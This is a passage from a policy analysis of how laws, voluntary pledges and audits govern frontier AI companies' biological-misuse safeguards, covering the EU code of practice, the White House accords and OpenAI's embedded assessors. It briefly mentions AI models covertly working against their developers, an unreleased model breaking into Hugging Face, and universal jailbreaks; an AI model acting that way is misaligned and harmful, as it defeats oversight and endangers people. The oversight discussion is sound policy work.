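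A law could also guarantee access without giving anyone the power to block a release. In August, a group of Democratic senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that a rigorous and predictable evaluation process needs a basis in statute. Part of their argument was that companies would benefit from knowing the rules in advance.

The proposals in the House are more modest. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the science committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to sideline, though companies could still decline its tests. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one but could ignore its recommendations.

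## The EU code of practice: a voluntary code tied to a law

The European Union has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to an advanced model, test it, fine the company and order the model off the market. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the abilities of the most advanced models. These providers must assess and reduce such risks, including the risk that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack.

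The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) came out that July. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider can use other appropriate methods to show that it complies with the law. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But according to GovAI, the Commission also draws on the code when judging companies that did not sign.

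The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

It is less clear whether the duties cover specialised biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act's wording ambiguous on models such as ESM3, which designs proteins, and argues that including them would be desirable. The Act may also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

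### What the code requires on biology

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. The safety chapter, much like the companies' own policies, describes this as the risk that a model could significantly lower the barriers for a malicious actor or significantly increase the harm an attack could do. The second possibility includes help for experts, which the Frontier Model Forum's shared threshold leaves out.

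The company sets its own measurable levels of risk and states which safeguards each level requires. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. This rule makes no exception for a rival's carelessness, unlike OpenAI's clause on competitors. (The part on protecting models from theft does take rivals into account. It exempts a model that is less capable than an open-weight model anyone can already download.)

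The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and further training meant to undo a model's refusals. It doesn't define "sufficiently". The word can hardly mean unbreakable, because the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a safeguard that takes seven hours of expert effort to break is robust enough.

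The European Commission is more definite about reporting. Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report compares the risk with and without safeguards and describes the safeguards' limitations. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for the model's safety, it must finish a new assessment before the change reaches customers.

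That last rule deals with a weakness of one-off tests, which cover only the version tested. But the company first decides whether a change is serious enough for the rule to apply. Rivals would see at most a published summary, so the report is less useful for reassuring them than for informing the regulator.

The code also recognises the value of reducing biological risk without unduly limiting biomedical uses, but sets no limit on false refusals, so a company could probably satisfy the safety chapter by blocking nearly all biology requests.

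Companies must also say who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. The code suggests that a large company have at least one executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's policy described a senior risk role in detail, so on this point the code goes beyond what most companies had promised on their own.

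### Outside evaluation and its two exceptions

Signatories must test their models for each systemic risk and also have independent external evaluators test them. The evaluators need adequate access and time. For most tests, the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate time, not as a fixed minimum. SecureBio had 15 business days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which suggests that even a fairly good outside test was rushed.

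A company can skip outside evaluation if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A company can also skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. This sensibly avoids spending scarce evaluators' time on every small update.

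But under such an exception, a company in OpenAI's position could have made a decent case for skipping the outside test that uncovered GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals, because the model's biological abilities were close to its predecessor's. The exception depends on known differences between models, and outside testers are useful partly because they find differences the company doesn't know about.

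The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company under test. Like AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, it doesn't expressly exclude dependence on a rival company. When evaluators examine a model after its release, the company must not take legal or technical action against them for publishing what they find, and it can't usually delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the company doesn't have to choose the same evaluator for its next model.

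### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Amazon and Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Its partial signing makes little difference to biosecurity, since the safety chapter contains the duties on biological risk.

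Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. The code covers xAI, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not Meta, which is a member. The Act applies to both companies if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU.

### What GovAI would add

The code leaves companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk. GovAI argues in its October 2026 study that this discretion makes oversight harder in three ways.

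Results are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and formats. Trusted access and other special arrangements also get less consistent attention than the standard public version, even though vetted users may face fewer filters, which makes protection depend more on the model's own refusals.

Finally, the AI Office can see little of how companies monitor and respond to new findings. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as ten days after a company learns that its model was involved in a death. But the five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September involved no reported harm, so those deadlines probably would not have applied.

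GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up ways to monitor biological risk after release, pass on worrying findings and report incidents;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they resist deliberate misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

Linking thresholds to responses would address Panjabi's complaint about thresholds with no agreed response. The recommendation on safeguards resembles GovAI's earlier proposal for a common measure, but here the results would go to a regulator that could act on them. In the two-company example, better reporting would raise p, the chance of detecting a breach, and the Act already provides a possible F, the loss that follows.

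Some of the recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the code. The experts who led the drafting suggested a review about every two years, which may be too slow for biological tests that can become outdated within months.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Act's duties on these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission also opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on the models and whistleblowers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Whistleblowers may be especially useful for biosecurity, because an employee could reveal that a company had quietly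 loosened a classifier for one large customer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the companies. The questions are relevant to biological safeguards, although the requests came shortly after several hacking incidents.

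On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal under these rules, or a finding about any company's biological safeguards.

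Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Office has few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts behind the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. They cited Britain's institute as a model for hiring because it pays more and recruits much faster.

The Office has hired outside help for biology. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Commission as part of a group led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which also includes GovAI and SaferAI. With these tests and its new powers, the Office could examine a model without an invitation, which SecureBio cannot do alone. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models by agreement with the company, so it is writing tests for the regulator of one of its clients.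 That may be hard to avoid while so few organisations can do this work, but both clients should know about it.

### California's law and the dispute over adequacy

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies much more on a company's own promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain significant changes to it. They must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to hire any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

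The larger difference is what counts as a violation. Suppose one company promises in its framework to block 99 percent of dangerous biology requests, and another promises "reasonable safeguards". If both block 90 percent, the first would violate SB 53 by breaking its promise, while the second might not. The European Commission could tell both that their safeguards are inadequate.

Even the European fine may not remove the incentive to weaken safeguards. Suppose weakening them would gain a company 2 percent of its annual turnover. The maximum fine of 3 percent would deter it only if the chance of having to pay were above two in three. Withdrawal of the model from the EU market is a stronger threat. If the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU and would lose a year of those sales, a chance above one in ten is enough. But the Commission would have to be willing to take a popular model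 away from European customers, and it has not yet done so.

The law should therefore deter drastic weakening better than a pledge does, because a company that switched off its biology classifier would find it very hard to defend itself. Smaller reductions are harder to judge, because the code has no figure for what counts as "appropriate" safeguards. A company that moved from Filter A to the more permissive Filter B in the earlier example could argue that the change helped science and that its safeguards were still appropriate, and it might be right.

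The standard also depends on what the industry does. The European Commission defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so the standard could fall if they all relaxed their safeguards together. The code partly guards against this by saying that companies will often need to match the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research and technology. One company's better classifier could then raise what the Commission expects of its rivals.

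For that to happen, the AI Office has to decide what counts as the state of the art in biological safeguards, either in guidance or in a case against a company. A published minimum would be more useful to rivals than a confidential settlement, because each company would know what the others had to maintain.

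## Two White House pledges, 2023 and 2026

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. The White House has instead asked AI companies for promises, first under President Biden in 2023 and again under President Trump in 2026. Both pledges name biological risk. The 2023 pledge included no way to check whether companies kept it. Under the 2026 pledge, each company is supposed to hire an auditor.

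### The commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The most important of the pledge's eight parts for biosecurity was red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside a company try to make its models behave dangerously. The companies promised that this testing would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among other subjects. They also promised to share information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards, to protect the weights (the parameters) of unreleased models, and to report publicly on capabilities and safety tests.

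None of this committed a company to keep a particular safeguard in place. A company could test a model for biological dangers, find some, report them and release the model anyway without violating its pledge.

The July text also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so it didn't cover a model that merely matched the best existing one. In September the White House extended it to models more powerful than the company's own best. That still left out smaller and cheaper models, which can matter, as Anthropic's bird flu case showed.

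### Thirty yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well the 16 companies had kept their promises. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, for a total of 480 judgements. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company's own staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered the listed risks. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers counted only what they had found by 31 December 2024.

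OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 52 percent. If all indicators count equally, OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 and Apple satisfied 4.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 percent, but membership may not be the cause. All six were also among the first seven signatories, and Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories tended to score higher. The members are also large companies that publish long documents about their models, and the scores were based only on documents. Sixteen companies are too few to separate these explanations.

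The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen at zero. This commitment had three indicators: security around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average implies that the other five companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned only about half of the points available to them.

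Weak protection of weights is a biosecurity problem because a thief can run a stolen model without the company's classifiers and train away its refusals. However, the average is a little unfair because some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them.

### What public evidence can miss

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Companies also have reasonable grounds for not disclosing how they protect their model weights, because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies could reveal more than they do without harming their security or business.

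The scores could also be too high, because the study used only what companies had published about themselves and left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. This was fair in the sense that every company controlled its own score, but a company could describe a good safety programme, run it badly and still get full marks.

Yes-or-no scoring also hides differences in quality. A company that asked two biologists to try a model for an afternoon could earn the same point as one that spent months testing it. Biology has little weight in the total because it appears mainly in the indicator on which risks the red-teaming covered. A company that ignored biology and did everything else would lose roughly one point and score 97 percent. The study is therefore good evidence of how openly companies account for a broad pledge, but it provides little evidence about their biological safeguards.

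The study also can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and some companies would have done red-teaming anyway.

Wang and colleagues draw three lessons for later pledges. A commitment should specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should fit the kind of company that signs it. It should also let the public verify what companies do, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing.

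### Four layers of control

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

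- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

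Suppose a salesperson at one of these companies persuades an engineer to switch off the biology classifier for a large customer. In the first layer, a monitoring system should record that the customer's requests no longer pass through the classifier. The internal team should notice the record and ask who approved the exemption. If the team doesn't, the external auditor should find the gap when comparing the customer list with the classifier's logs. The board committee would then make sure somebody restored the classifier or justified the exemption.

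This improves on the 2023 pledge, which had no equivalent of the second and fourth layers. It also goes further than many companies' own policies. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the policies they scored no points on internal auditor involvement, and OpenAI's framework promises outside testing only under certain conditions.

The accord does less well when measured against the three lessons from 2023. It doesn't define what counts as a working control, so a company could satisfy the biosecurity part with either a strict classifier or a weak one. The same text applies to OpenAI and to Nvidia, which is best known for its chips. The accord provides for verification, but the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the public.

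The signatories also changed. xAI signed in 2026 but not in 2023, which is useful because it does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but did not sign the 2026 accord.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. The White House now lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

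The board meeting is the least firm of the five. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that a company "will aim to have" its committee meet by that date. The same statement describes the controls largely in terms of models that get into computer systems unexpectedly, which reflects the summer's hacking incidents. The roadmaps are also to cover biosecurity, according to CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site.

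The minimum standards are internal, so each company writes its own. An auditor could confirm that all six companies meet their own standards even if their classifiers differ as widely as the refusal rates in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark. A less demanding standard would also be easier to pass. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, which could eventually solve this problem. The December dates don't cover that work.

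They also don't include a date for finishing an audit, and a late audit may not deter a breach. In the repeated version of the two-company example, keeping safeguards pays if δᵏ ≥ ½. Suppose a period is three months and the company values next period's earnings at 0.9 of today's (δ = 0.9). Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the prospect of an audit exposing a breach would deter the company if exposure came within six quarters, but not if it took seven.

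The calculation also assumes that the rival learns of the breach. If the auditor tells only the board, company B may never hear that company A has loosened its classifier, however quickly the auditor works. The board could still correct the breach, and its members may worry about liability if they don't, but the companies would have little new reason to trust one another.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

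OpenAI had signed agreements with outside assessors before these deadlines existed. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this claim plausible.

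Most of their work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | Main subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work | METR sets priorities within the agreed run; the test of monitors is only provisionally agreed |
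| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; unpaid; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Depending on the project, the assessors can examine unreleased models, training data, source code and the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems, much of which outsiders rarely see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that its staff can read models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

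However, OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

The publication terms let OpenAI ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

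The right to report refusals matters a lot because readers will trust the conclusions more if they learn that OpenAI turned down one of thirty requests than if it turned down fifteen. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so if Transluce found signs of a similar problem, the board committee would hear about it but the public wouldn't.

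### The complaint about access

MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work.

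Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators notice what they would otherwise miss, and the same would be true in biology. For example, a document may describe how the company reviews exemptions from its classifier, but an employee could mention that nobody has had time to review them for months.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

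The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Seven weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It then accepted less access in what it calls a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work itself, but worries that OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's pledge, which its announcement did not mention.

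OpenAI's reply also has some merit. A company that has just had serious security incidents has reason to be careful about whom it lets into its systems, and a six-week trial is a sensible way to find problems. Whether the critics or OpenAI prove right depends mostly on the fuller assessments planned for 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole approach may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

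Full employee access may also matter less for biology than for alignment. Apollo argues, in part, that a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, when nobody outside has tested it. Most biological misuse would involve a model that customers can already use, and SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals without working inside OpenAI. But Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every version in use. That applies fully to biology, and an evaluator who sees only the model cannot check those procedures.

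### Whether the auditors cover biology

The published assignments of the four assessors at OpenAI do not include biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but these safeguards are for models during training and internal use.

OpenAI had described a broader programme two months earlier. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to test, among other things, whether safeguards survive jailbreaks and whether they prevent uplift in biology and hacking. Later phases may therefore cover biology, but OpenAI chose to start elsewhere. That choice is understandable after a summer of hacking incidents, and other outsiders were already testing OpenAI's biological safeguards. SecureBio examined GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the UK AI Security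 Institute tests the safeguards under what OpenAI describes as an ongoing collaboration.

Since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", OpenAI could reasonably argue that these tests fulfil the biosecurity part of the third layer. But neither arrangement, as publicly described, includes a check on exemptions that would catch the salesperson and the engineer in the earlier example.

The answer for the other five signatories was still open in early December, because they had until the end of the month to hire an auditor. On a plain reading of the accord, the auditor assesses the controls in the first layer, which include biosecurity. A company whose auditor looked only at hacking and alignment would have kept only part of its promise. The summary of the deadlines would not show this, because a company can truthfully report hiring an external auditor without saying what the auditor will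 examine.

### What a rigorous audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) set out a much more demanding idea of an audit eight months before the accord. It defines an auditor as someone who verifies a company's claims about safety and security and evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, so those organizations know the proposal well.

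It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. Biological weapons fall under misuse. For each kind, the auditor would check the company's conduct against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The last comparison would stop a company from passing merely because its own standards were easy to meet.

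The auditor would also examine the whole company, including models used only internally. This requires governance records and staff interviews as well as access to the models.

Access determines how much an audit can establish. Suppose that a company has 2,000 business customers and has quietly exempted 20 of them from its biology classifier. If the auditor can choose 50 customers at random from the full list, the chance of finding at least one exemption is about 40 percent. With 300 customers, it rises to about 96 percent. If the company chooses which customers the auditor sees, the chance may be zero however many it shows. (The numbers are invented.)

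Brundage and colleagues express such differences as four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The first level matches best practice in early 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company's risks. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

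For the accord, this means that even an excellent auditor hired this December probably could not rule out that a determined company was hiding a weakened safeguard. Audits at the first two levels should still catch many of the mistakes made by an honest but careless company. That would be valuable if, as seems likely, competitive pressure to weaken safeguards mostly leads to small exemptions and postponed repairs.

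OpenAI's pilots have some features of the second level, such as access to unreleased models and internal records, but they are short and much narrower in scope. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change. An auditor would periodically do a thorough review of slow-moving matters such as governance, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for settings that can change overnight. Biological safeguards particularly need the automated checks because some models' BioTIER results changed quickly.

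The proposal would also protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial relationships, wait for a period before moving between a company and an audit role, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI chose its assessors, and it had considered buying one of them, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information relayed by Mowshowitz. Goodfire declined, which is a good sign that it wants to stay independent, but an auditor that OpenAI considered buying is an awkward choice to judge the company publicly.

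Finally, auditors need oversight too. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The risk of losing accreditation would discourage auditors from being too lenient, which may do more for their independence in the long run than a list of disclosures.

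### Who counts as an auditor

The accord contains none of these rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the promise through assessments of very different quality. One company might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable result. Customers could easily mistake that result for an endorsement of the whole system.

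Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Formal qualifications for auditors would probably help firms like hers compete with small research groups. She discloses this interest, and the objection doesn't depend on it. Bak-Coleman, who has no apparent interest of this kind, makes similar complaints about the evaluators' own standard, and Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation.

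Deciding what the qualification should be is harder, because few people have both kinds of expertise an audit needs. An accountant or security assessor knows how to check that a control worked all year, while a virologist can judge whether an answer the control failed to block was dangerous. Desai accepts that neither background is enough for every part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting. For example, an assurance firm could examine the records of a biology classifier while a group like SecureBio tested the classifier itself.

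Strict requirements could also make qualified auditors scarce, with six companies trying to hire one in the same month. It would make sense to allow mixed teams with full disclosure for the first audits, and to tighten the requirements once enough people can meet them.

### A start, or a substitute for law

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the accord only "a start". The text is consistent with that view, since it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

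There is a good case for starting with voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to dates nine weeks after signing, which is far faster than Congress would have moved. Nobody has yet completed an audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe, so a law written now might require the wrong things. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of voluntary commitments, concede that such commitments let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. If the first audits show which records an auditor needs, a later law could require companies to keep them.

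The companies that signed in 2023 also said their commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues, but three years later there was still no such federal law, and the White House asked for another pledge. In DNA synthesis, sixteen years passed between the first voluntary federal guidance and a funding rule backed by real checks. A voluntary pledge may even delay a law by making one look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that signing can give the illusion of significant action.

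Panjabi objects that the accord leaves the companies largely free to decide what their safeguards should look like and when a biological risk is serious enough to act on. Better auditing alone wouldn't fix this, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own process and still have no basis for saying that it should have acted sooner.

He proposes three warning signs, each with a measure to go with it:

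- somebody without advanced training uses AI to overcome laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgement, which calls for independent red-teaming before models are deployed;
- somebody orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory, which calls for ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools;
- evidence shows that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, which calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers, makers of benchtop synthesisers and automated laboratories.

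These signs are better than "the model answered a dangerous question", because they concern what people can do in a laboratory. They are less automatic than his example from the White House, though. The first two measures are mainly ways of noticing the danger, and he doesn't specify what a company must then do to its model. People could also dispute the meaning of "substantially", as they could with "significantly" in the Frontier Model Forum's threshold. The trial with 153 novices would not have settled whether the third sign had appeared.

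A company could still use the idea in the roadmap it owes by 31 December. For example, it could commit to restricting a model to vetted users within a week if an outside evaluator reports that novices with the model succeed at a named harmless laboratory task twice as often as novices without it. An auditor could check this commitment because it specifies the evidence, the action and the deadline. The commitment would be even more useful if all six companies adopted it, since none would then have to restrict its model while a rival with the same test result kept selling its own.

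## Developers and models outside the agreements

Even if all six companies that signed the White House accord kept strong biological safeguards, a person seeking dangerous help could turn to a developer that had made no such promise. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues pooled the answers of four leading closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. For about 60 percent of BioTIER's dangerous requests, at least one of the four gave an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, so if the other three developers had matched its safeguards, the four models together would probably have answered very few. But anyone could have downloaded DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model that answered 95 percent of the requests by itself.

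That comparison makes the leading companies' safeguards look less useful than they are. BioTIER doesn't score whether an answer is correct, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is much less capable than the best closed models. An attacker would want the most capable model that will help. The leading companies' safeguards therefore restrict access to abilities that more permissive models lack, and they are more useful when that gap in ability is larger.

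Developers outside the agreements include Chinese companies, other makers of open-weight models, and scientists who build specialised biological models. Signing an agreement does not guarantee strong safeguards. Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, but its models in BioTIER refused only 9 to 10 percent of dangerous requests.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests. But users run their own copies, so the developer can't enforce the use of a classifier or close anyone's account. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that users can also remove the safeguards and that the developer can't recall the model. OpenAI could repair GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals before anyone outside the company had a copy, but after an open release a developer can repair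 only the next version.

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached the scores of the leading open-weight models on a general index. The top open-weight model overall was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the top American one was Ergo, from Amazon, a member of the Frontier Model Forum. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects, partly with unpublished questions. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) relays an estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

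| Source | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | The best available | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | The best available | Hacking | 4–7 months |

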